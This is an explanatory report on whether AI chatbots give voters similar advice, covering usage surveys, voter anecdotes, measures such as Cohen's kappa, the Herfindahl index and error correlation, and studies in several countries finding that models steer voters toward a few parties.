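# Similar voting advice from a few AI chatbots: evidence, effects on elections, and remedies

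## How voters use chatbots, and why similar answers might matter

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some voters asked general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about candidates, parties and ballot measures (proposed laws or constitutional changes that voters accept or reject directly). A handful of companies run the best-known chatbots. If their products give similar answers, many voters may in effect be consulting the same adviser. That could change who wins. It could also weaken an old reason for trusting majorities, which is that many people have judged the question separately.

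Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, had dozens of local contests on her primary ballot. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how she photographed the ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whom to choose. Claude declined. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting, and Claude linked to voter guides and went through each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who looked likely to take one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced.

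Other voters had similar conversations. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican and self-described libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT before Georgia's May primary which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted at first, but suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor after he told it to go by the candidates' voting history. In West Virginia, a graphic designer named Adam Johnson reminded ChatGPT that it had once refused to discuss politics with him. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose, and he spent hours working on his ballot with it.

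In all three cases, the chatbot stopped refusing once the voter gave it a value or a criterion. But journalists look for voters with a story to tell, who may not be typical. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) also describes chatbots recommending candidates. However, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, even though its sample request already named a priority, the cost of living.

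### How many people ask

Far fewer people ask an AI assistant about an election than use one at all, and far fewer still ask one how to vote.

In the US, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center report cited in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). About a quarter use one daily, and 4% do so almost constantly (Pew Research Center, 2026). Far fewer get news from chatbots. In August 2026, 15% of adults said they did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% said they never did (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026).

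The best US figure on chatbot use for elections comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, shortly before the vote. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

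Multiplying 8% by 40% gives about 3% of US adults who sought help deciding how to vote. Given the margins of error in both figures, the share is between 2% and 4%, which is still several million people. The survey's wording is also imprecise, so some of these people may have wanted a way to decide rather than the name of a candidate, and some who asked only about positions may have received something close to advice.

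Other estimates are higher. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, written before the vote, predicted that 15% of voters would seek information from them. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites a figure of 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and notes that the answer depends on how one asks. Asking about politics in general and asking about one election this autumn can produce different numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% may do so at least occasionally. Yet 63% were not comfortable using one to help decide which candidate to support.

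Pew's 8% probably misses some exposure. Pew finished its interviews about two weeks before election day, so the figure leaves out voters who turned to an assistant at the last minute. It also describes adults rather than voters, and many adults don't vote in midterms. People can also read machine-written answers without opening an assistant. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% often or extremely often. These summaries can shape what a voter believes about a candidate, even though they are not voting advice.

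The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026), published after the vote, tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 US adults over the nine weeks to November 3, so its figures do not depend on what people remember or admit. Three-quarters visited a generative AI service in their browser, but only 5% encountered terms there about how and where to vote, compared with 47% on social media and 28% on news sites. These terms concern procedure, not the choice between candidates. The researchers could not see activity on phones or in apps, and they counted AI summaries under search engines. The result is consistent with many people using AI but few turning to it for elections. However, we cannot tell from the browsing data or from Pew's surveys, which all predate the vote, how many people an assistant helped to decide.

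Dutch figures look similar. Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, a consortium of Dutch universities asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), 10% thought it likely, 13% were undecided and 77% thought it unlikely. The survey asked about intentions, so it doesn't measure actual use. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% called it likely, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Pew's American figures also fall with age, from 11% of adults under 50 to 4% of those older. Use will grow if young people keep the habit. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, also describes current use as small and expects it to grow.

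### Why long ballots send voters to assistants

An American voter may have to vote on a governor, a school board, several judges and a set of measures on one ballot, then vote again a few months later. Stanford Impact Labs links low US turnout partly to these long ballots and frequent elections. It notes that printed or online voter guides help, but that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use them.

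Most people vote for president by party, but that shortcut often fails lower on the ballot. Party labels don't help voters choose between candidates in the same party's primary, and ballot measures have no party labels. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat in the Philadelphia Inquirer article, faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked for candidates who matched his values, narrowed the field to two Democrats and finished in under half an hour. Rikki Powers, in Baltimore, said his research took an hour with Claude, compared with about 20 hours for the previous election. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies how AI persuades people, used a chatbot for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who most closely matched his values.

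Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races that get little news coverage, but chatbots also have less information about those races. When Adam Johnson asked about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, ChatGPT could list the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but had found less detailed material on her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. He is still reluctant to dismiss the tools, since few voters would otherwise spend hours researching their options.

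### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a statistical system that a company trains on vast amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. The model's unaided answers about a politician depend largely on what that text contains about her. The company then tunes the model further, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, and training of this sort produces refusals like the one Taylor received. When a user asks something, the model receives the company's standing instructions along with the question. For recent or local matters, the product may also use retrieval, which means searching for web pages or documents and passing them to the model as a basis for the answer. Some products add information about the user saved from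 earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy notes that even with that memory switched off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location. The choice of words is also partly random, so the same question seldom gets exactly the same reply twice. Companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources, as the researcher Rafael Batista pointed out to NPR, so outsiders mostly have to infer this from the answers.

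A voting advice application, unlike a chatbot, is built to match a voter's answers on policy to party positions by a published method. AlgoSoc recommends the Dutch applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas in place of chatbots. The user agrees or disagrees with each statement on a fixed list, and the makers have already recorded every party's position on the same statements. The simplest scoring method counts matches, so a voter who agrees with a party on 21 of 30 statements has a 70% match with it, and the party with the highest score ranks first. Other methods give extra weight to topics the voter cares about. The same answers always produce the same ranking, and anyone who doubts a party's recorded position can look it up.

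Many voters also rely on the same application of this kind, and a wrong entry in its table of positions would mislead every user whose ranking depended on it. Sharing one source therefore cannot be the whole objection to assistants. Critics can find a wrong entry and have it corrected, but a lean in an assistant's answers is harder to locate, and it may come from any of the stages above.

### The argument in five premises

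The worry about similar advice is easiest to test as an argument with separate steps:

1. Many voters consult assistants about how to vote.
2. The assistants they consult are few.
3. Those assistants give similar advice.
4. Voters follow the advice.
5. The effects therefore add up across voters instead of cancelling out.

The usage surveys support only a weak version of the claim that many voters use chatbots. Three percent of adults is a small share of a national electorate, though it could be a larger share in a primary or among young voters. The claim that there are only a few assistants is easier to accept. To test the leading models, ISD chose the default consumer products of six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

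The concern about similar advice is that, across all voters, it might favour some options more than the voters' own values would. This could happen even if chatbots recommend different candidates to different people. Taylor and Chris Johnson received quite different recommendations because they supplied different values. Personal memory may also make answers differ. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, when memory was on. Voters who consult a chatbot also may not simply follow its advice. Powers checked some of Claude's links before he filled in his ballot, and Rand discussed his choices with friends who knew local politics better.

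The last line of the argument is an inference, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose that in a two-candidate race 3,000 voters will vote as their adviser recommends, and that without advice they would have split evenly. If each asks a different friend, and each friend is equally likely to favour either candidate, the recommendations nearly balance, and chance typically leaves one candidate ahead by about 55 votes, the square root of 3,000. If they all ask one assistant that recommends the same candidate to 60% of them, that candidate gains a lead of 600. But if the assistant matches each voter to the candidate who fits them, and their values divide evenly, neither candidate gains a lead, so in this example sharing an adviser does damage only when the adviser favours one candidate.

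People draw two separate conclusions from these premises. The first is that a candidate or measure may win that would have lost if voters had used their own judgment. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the chatbots' advice leans to one side, how many voters follow it and how close the race is. The question makes sense even to someone who thinks elections only add up preferences and have no right answer.

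The other conclusion is that majorities become less reliable. It rests on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which holds that a large majority of independent voters is almost surely right if each voter does better than chance. Voters are independent in this sense if, given the facts of the case, one voter's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Voters who all rely on one assistant will tend to make its mistakes together, so a thousand votes may provide little more evidence than one. Unlike the first conclusion, this one assumes that one option really is better. It can hold even in an election where the assistant's advice happened to be right and didn't change the result. But an assistant that judges better than the voters who follow it could change the result and make the majority more likely to be right.

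## What counts as the same advice, and what produces it

The worry about AI voting advice depends on assistants giving similar advice, but "similar" can mean several things, some of them harmless, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In a town voting on a bond to repair its schools, an assistant may give one voter the same answer every time she asks, or two assistants may give her the same answer. An assistant may tell nearly everyone in town to vote yes, or tell more people to vote yes than their own views would support. Two assistants may also get the same fact about the bond wrong.

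| Term | What it compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | One assistant's answers to the same question, repeated or reworded | Share of repeats with the same answer |
| Agreement | Different assistants' answers to the same question from the same voter | Percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa |
| Concentration | Recommendations across many different voters | Herfindahl index |
| Tilt | How often assistants recommend an option, against a stated benchmark | Difference in percentage points |
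| Error correlation | Different assistants' mistakes on questions with a right answer | Correlation of errors, effective number of advisers |

Assistants can be consistent without agreeing with each other, as when one always recommends yes on the bond and another always recommends no. Two assistants can also agree on every wording while both are inconsistent, for example if they recommend yes when the voter calls the bond "school repairs" and no when she calls it "a tax increase". *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues under different ways of asking. Models kept the same stance in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, but all nine leaned the same way on only 8 issues. Consistency also varies widely between models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referendums to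 leading models in the country's four national languages, and consistency across languages ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4.

Two assistants can agree on what to tell each voter without concentrating their advice on one party, for example if both send left-wing voters to one party and right-wing voters to another. Each assistant's advice can also be completely concentrated without the two ever agreeing, as when one sends all its users to the Greens and the other sends all its users to the Conservatives.

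Concentration does not always involve tilt, because it is fair where voters want the same thing. An assistant can also tilt while spreading its advice evenly. For example, if it recommends each of five parties to 20% of voters, but the smallest party suits only 5% of them, it tilts towards that party by 15 percentage points.

The size of a tilt depends on the benchmark. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini the views of German survey respondents on taxes, immigration and climate, and asked it to name one party for each person. One could compare its choices with how those people meant to vote, or with the party that experts place closest to their views on those three issues. If someone supports a party out of habit or because she likes its leader, Gemini's advice to her may look bad on the first benchmark and good on the second.

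Error correlation applies only to questions with a right answer, and it can be high while agreement is fairly low. Suppose two assistants each answer 95% of yes-or-no factual questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 90% of questions. Two assistants that are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, will agree on only 76%, but a voter who checks one against the other is much less likely to catch a mistake than a voter who compares the first two.

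### Putting numbers on sameness

Percentage agreement is the share of questions on which two assistants give the same answer. It can mislead when both give one answer most of the time. In Barmettler's study, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 40. Even if their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would match about 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

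κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected from how often each assistant gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Grok and Mistral, 79% agreement would give a kappa of 0, and 90% would give about 0.52.

A shared habit of saying no could defeat a ballot measure, but kappa largely removes that habit from the score. A study of ballot advice should therefore report tilt alongside kappa.

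The Herfindahl index, which economists use for market shares, can measure how concentrated recommendations are. It is the sum of the squares of each option's share. If five parties each get 20% of recommendations, the index is 0.20. If one party gets 60% and four get 10% each, it is 0.40. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of options, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The score means little unless it is compared with how the voters themselves are spread across the parties.

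A similar idea puts a number on how much independent information several advisers provide. Suppose each of *k* advisers is right with the same probability *s*, and score each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of a single score is *s*(1−*s*). If the advisers are independent, the variance of their average score is *s*(1−*s*)/*k*, so it shrinks as advisers are added. If every pair has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1+(*k*−1)ρ, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. The number of independent advisers that would give the same variance is then:

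effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k*−1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models' forecasts. Three assistants with that correlation have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more assistants of the same kind hardly raises this number, because however large *k* becomes, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.3.

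The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. It also does not measure accuracy. One adviser who is right 95% of the time is a better guide than nine independent advisers who are each right 55% of the time, even though the formula counts the first as one adviser and the others as nine.

### Hard cases

If the polls close at 8 p.m. and every assistant gives that time, agreement and concentration are both total, and nobody should want more variety. Error correlation can't be calculated because there are no errors.

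If every assistant matches the same values to the same party, as a voting advice application does, the assistants agree completely, but their advice still differs between voters with different values. The risk is that they all make the same bad match, which then affects every voter with those values. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) describes five models in Japan steering left-leaning voters to a single party although other parties held similar positions.

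How a study counts refusals can decide its result. If all assistants decline to answer, they agree perfectly but give no advice. If two assistants refuse the same 90 questions out of 100 and disagree on the other ten, their agreement is 90% with refusals counted and zero without them. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the referendum analysis because it refused 98% of the questions in the main test. Assistants that all described one candidate's record but declined to discuss her opponent's would also agree with each other, and might help one side.

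All assistants might favour a measure because the evidence for it is strong, for example if it corrects a drafting mistake in an old law and auditors expect it to cost nothing. Their unanimous advice to vote yes may differ from how uninformed voters would have voted, but match how the same voters would choose if they knew what the measure did. Few measures are this easy to judge. Two people can accept the same estimate of what a school bond will cost and still vote differently because one cares more about schools and the other about her tax bill, so evidence alone would not justify giving both the same recommendation.

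Finally, all the assistants may rely on one website. The agreement score is the same whether that website is a good source, such as the county election office's page on where to vote, or a poor one, such as a campaign's page about its opponent. In the second case, a voter who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's will wrongly believe she has confirmed the claim, because both answers come from the same page.

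### How alike the models are

Concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, predates voting advice from chatbots. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formally models it with two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but the two humans' mistakes are independent of each other. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

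Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each of two hiring firms does better by choosing an algorithm available to both, whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if both used human evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second gets the second-ranked candidate, even though the ranking may have misjudged everyone. A separate evaluation would have given that firm an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

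This result doesn't transfer directly to elections, because two firms can't hire the same person, while any number of voters can choose the same candidate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one such hiring market and concluded that even there, monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. But the original result does show that a tool can outperform each person's own judgment yet leave the group worse off.

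Voters can choose among several assistants, so it matters to them whether different companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace's leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also used 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13%.

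Two students who had never met would also share more wrong answers than random choice predicts, because people who write multiple-choice tests make some wrong answers tempting. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The best models may be converging, or the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers.

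Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 requests with no right answer that people had sent to chatbots, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

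For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team has a sound comparison with human answers, and people have long called time a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the answers measurably more varied, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

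Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared models with human readers in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. They took 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 picks each, two readers shared about 4 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared nearly 9. Much of that overlap arises because both pick sentences of similar length from similar places. After correcting for this, the agreement score was 0.04 for two readers, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 0.27 for two runs of GPT-5.4. Two rival companies' models thus agreed almost as closely as one model did with itself. However, the median across all pairs of models was 0.09, so this pair was unusually close. Pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.06 and pairs from 2026 scored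 0.18, but the study cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of larger ones.

Recent models also share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a trusted answer. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. For five smaller open models, the correlation was only 0.20. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for the smaller models, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that good models share errors only because the questions they get wrong are all hard.

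Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

None of these tasks is voting advice, but Barmettler's comparison comes closer because it uses a Swiss voting advice questionnaire. Leading models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3%, higher than the 88.6% among politicians of the same party. The score is lenient, since two respondents who always differed by one step, such as "yes" and "rather yes", would still get about 94%. But the politicians were scored the same way, so the models' answers were more alike than those of party colleagues.

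### What makes assistants agree

The best reason for agreement is shared evidence. Two assistants that read a ballot measure correctly will describe it the same way, so some convergence will come simply from models improving. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models calculate metrics from transcripts, including the share of specific items in the text. Newer models from different providers agreed more on this share than older ones had because they were counting better, as shown by results closer to those of a simple counting rule. Even so, the correlation between providers was only 0.61.

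A less reassuring reason is that companies train their models on much of the same public web, which contains common myths as well as common knowledge. Companies keep their training data secret, so it is hard to show how much this contributes. If national differences in data mattered a lot, models from the same country should agree more than models from different countries, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe found almost no difference. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed on 6 of 46 hard science questions, and that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample is small, and a flawed question would produce the same pattern as a shared misconception.

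Models can also share a gap in their training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts and found that the average correlation of their errors rose from 0.42 for events before the training cutoff to 0.62 for events after it. Models without information probably fall back on the same cautious guess. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since forecasters who sensibly put an event at 30% will all err in the same direction if it happens. The same effect may inflate the 0.77 used above. Still, a candidate who entered politics last spring poses much the same problem as an event after the cutoff, unless the assistant searches the web.

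Similar tuning could also make models' answers more alike, since companies reward many of the same qualities, such as helpfulness and caution. Barmettler cites earlier research in which models started near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested whether tuning causes shared errors by training three small models to judge responses. The correlation among the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So tuning alone probably doesn't explain the higher correlation among leading models, although the test used only one tuning method on small models, and the task wasn't political.

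AI chatbots that search the web often cite different sources. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recorded the web pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited in answer to the same questions. Of the 528 pages, 96% appeared in only one engine's answers, as did 89% of the websites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) likewise found that most platforms cite many sites that other platforms rarely or never use.

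Different pages can repeat the same press release, so separate citations don't guarantee separate information. Sources may also overlap more for obscure subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a study of consumer searches, concluded that AI engines rely on concentrated, shared sources for niche names, and school board candidates are niche names too. Different sources can also produce similar answers. *Ask Again* (2026) found that when ChatGPT ran the same search twice, its two ranked lists had a similarity of 0.82 if it cited the same websites and 0.77 if it cited different ones.

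The last cause is prominence. Well-known names appear more often in training text and in search results, and when a voter states no preferences, the assistant has little other information to use. In the Japanese study, three of the five models named the ruling party in 41 to 50% of answers when the voter gave no policy view. Prominence may explain this result, or it may reflect a reasonable guess about what an unknown voter would want.

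Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can switch off web search, replace candidates' names with letters, or compare a model before and after tuning. If two assistants stop agreeing once the names are replaced, the names probably caused the agreement.

The cause matters because agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the assistants would have disagreed if the answer had been wrong. Suppose each of three assistants is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and all three say yes, the odds that yes is correct are (7/3)³ to 1, a probability of about 93%. If all three copied one website that is right 70% of the time, the probability is still 70%. And if they all recommend the incumbent because her name is familiar, they would have done so whether or not she was the better candidate, so their agreement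 is not evidence that she is.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time overall. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. So when assistants all agree on a factual question, a voter has reason to be more confident in the answer, but much less than the number of assistants suggests. There may be no correct answer to how much extra tax better schools are worth, and the test of advice on that question is whether it fits the voter who asked.

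## Advice on parties and candidates

An assistant can tailor its advice to each voter's views and still send too many people to the same party. To test for this, researchers write short descriptions of voters, ask models which party each one should support, and compare the answers with a benchmark, such as the party whose positions are closest to the voter's. They have done this in the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany and Japan. The models usually chose a party on the voter's side of politics, but had much more trouble choosing between parties on that side.

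### Liberals and conservatives

The simplest test comes from the United States. *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*, an unsigned web page from the AI Voting Advice Project about ongoing research, reports how 12 models advised six invented voters. One described himself as socially and economically liberal, and another as socially and economically conservative. Two usually, but not always, agreed with one of the parties. The last two agreed with a party on the issues but disliked how it pursued its goals. Each asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican, and the models could reply only with one of those two words or a refusal. Each model answered each voter 20 times, ten times with the Democrats named first and ten with the Republicans first, for a total of 1,440 answers.

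Just over half of the answers (740) were refusals. The other 700 all named the party that the voter leaned towards, which was the Democrats for liberals and the Republicans for conservatives.

This test is easy because four of the six voters had already named the party they agreed with. It also differs from ordinary use because it permitted only a short list of answers. Ordinarily, an assistant can avoid choosing a party, as nearly all the answers in the Princeton audit did. With only two parties, a model that can tell which side a voter is on can also tell which party fits. In a primary, or in a country with many parties, it still has to choose among similar options.

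### Two parties out of fifteen

Before the general election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, matched voters to parties. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes the method. The authority used statements from the voting advice applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build voter profiles that each matched one party's positions, so it knew which party ought to come first. It then asked the assistants for the three parties that suited each profile best. Accounts of the number of profiles differ. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for every party in parliament.

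Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the assistants' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, in over 56% of cases. For one assistant, the figure was more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%. Four other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

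If the profiles covered 15 parties equally, perfect matching would have given any two parties a combined share of only about 13% of first places. The assistants gave two parties 55% of their recommendations. Even if they had spread the other 45% evenly over the remaining 13 parties, the effective number of parties (the inverse of the Herfindahl index) would have been only about six.

The authority describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which chatbots steer left-wing voter profiles to one party on the left and right-wing profiles to one on the right. Joost van der Burgt, the project manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick a party that looks like a safe choice on the voter's side. The two favoured parties were expected to win the most seats, which fits that explanation. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage,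 surprisingly often. They neglected the CDA even though it was catching up with the PVV in the polls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

The 56% is not an estimate of what real Dutch users were told. Far more people support the PVV than some of the smallest parties, so more of the recommendations for the PVV would be correct among real voters. The clearest evidence of bad advice is how the chatbots treated profiles that matched a small party exactly, because the party's size shouldn't affect the recommendation in those cases.

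The election result cannot show whether the assistants' advice affected the vote. The two parties they recommended most, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, both lost seats. The assistants recommended D66 and the CDA much less often, yet D66 narrowly won the most votes and the CDA went from five seats to 18. Without the advice, however, the PVV might have lost more seats and the CDA might have gained more. Measuring the effect would require comparing people who used an assistant with similar voters who did not. The effect was probably small, since few people in the Dutch survey described earlier planned to ask an assistant.

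In a Danish test, models' recommendations were also concentrated on a few parties, but of different kinds. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues built fictitious voters from political candidates' answers to an online questionnaire, and asked models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, to recommend parties to them. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked Venstre or the Conservative People's Party first, although both are long-established. So models don't always favour parties at the edges of the political spectrum, as they did in the Netherlands, or the best-known parties.

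Brandl and her colleagues also had the models fill in the candidate questionnaire. Their answers put the models in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and a smaller party, The Alternative. Neither party is among the three that the researchers single out as over-recommended. A model's own answers to political questions are therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

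### Measuring how well a party fits

The Dutch profiles each followed one party's positions, but most real voters agree with different parties on different issues. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, William John Atkinson and Paul Saproza used survey responses from 6,022 Germans who said they had voted in the 2025 federal election. The survey asked for their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, each on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5.

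Atkinson and Saproza measured how well each party fitted each voter with a score called congruence. For party *j*, it is:

congruence*ⱼ* = −Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* × |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position on the same scale, and *wᵢ* is how much the voter cares about it. The party positions come from a 2024 survey of country experts. The score is the sum of the gaps between voter and party on each issue, each multiplied by the issue's importance, with a minus sign in front. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0, and with three issues the worst possible score is −150.

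Suppose a voter places herself at 9 on immigration, where 11 means the tightest restrictions, and gives the issue an importance of 5. She is at 6 on taxes, with an importance of 3, and at 4 on climate, with an importance of 2. Party A stands at 10, 8 and 9 on these issues, so its score is −(5×1 + 3×2 + 2×5) = −21. Party B stands at 6, 6 and 5, so its score is −(5×3 + 3×0 + 2×1) = −17. Party B has the higher score and so fits her better overall, although Party A is closer to her on the issue she cares about most.

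Atkinson and Saproza call the party with the highest score the expert model's recommendation. It approximates what a voting advice application would suggest from the same information. They gave the voters' answers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to name one party for each voter. Gemini named the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of voters.

Many voters would have gained by following this advice, at least on these three issues. Gemini's choice matched their views better than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and worse in about 12%. In most of the rest, it chose the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84, which is like moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most interest. This is an argument for assistants,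 because the keenest users of voting advice applications tend to follow politics already.

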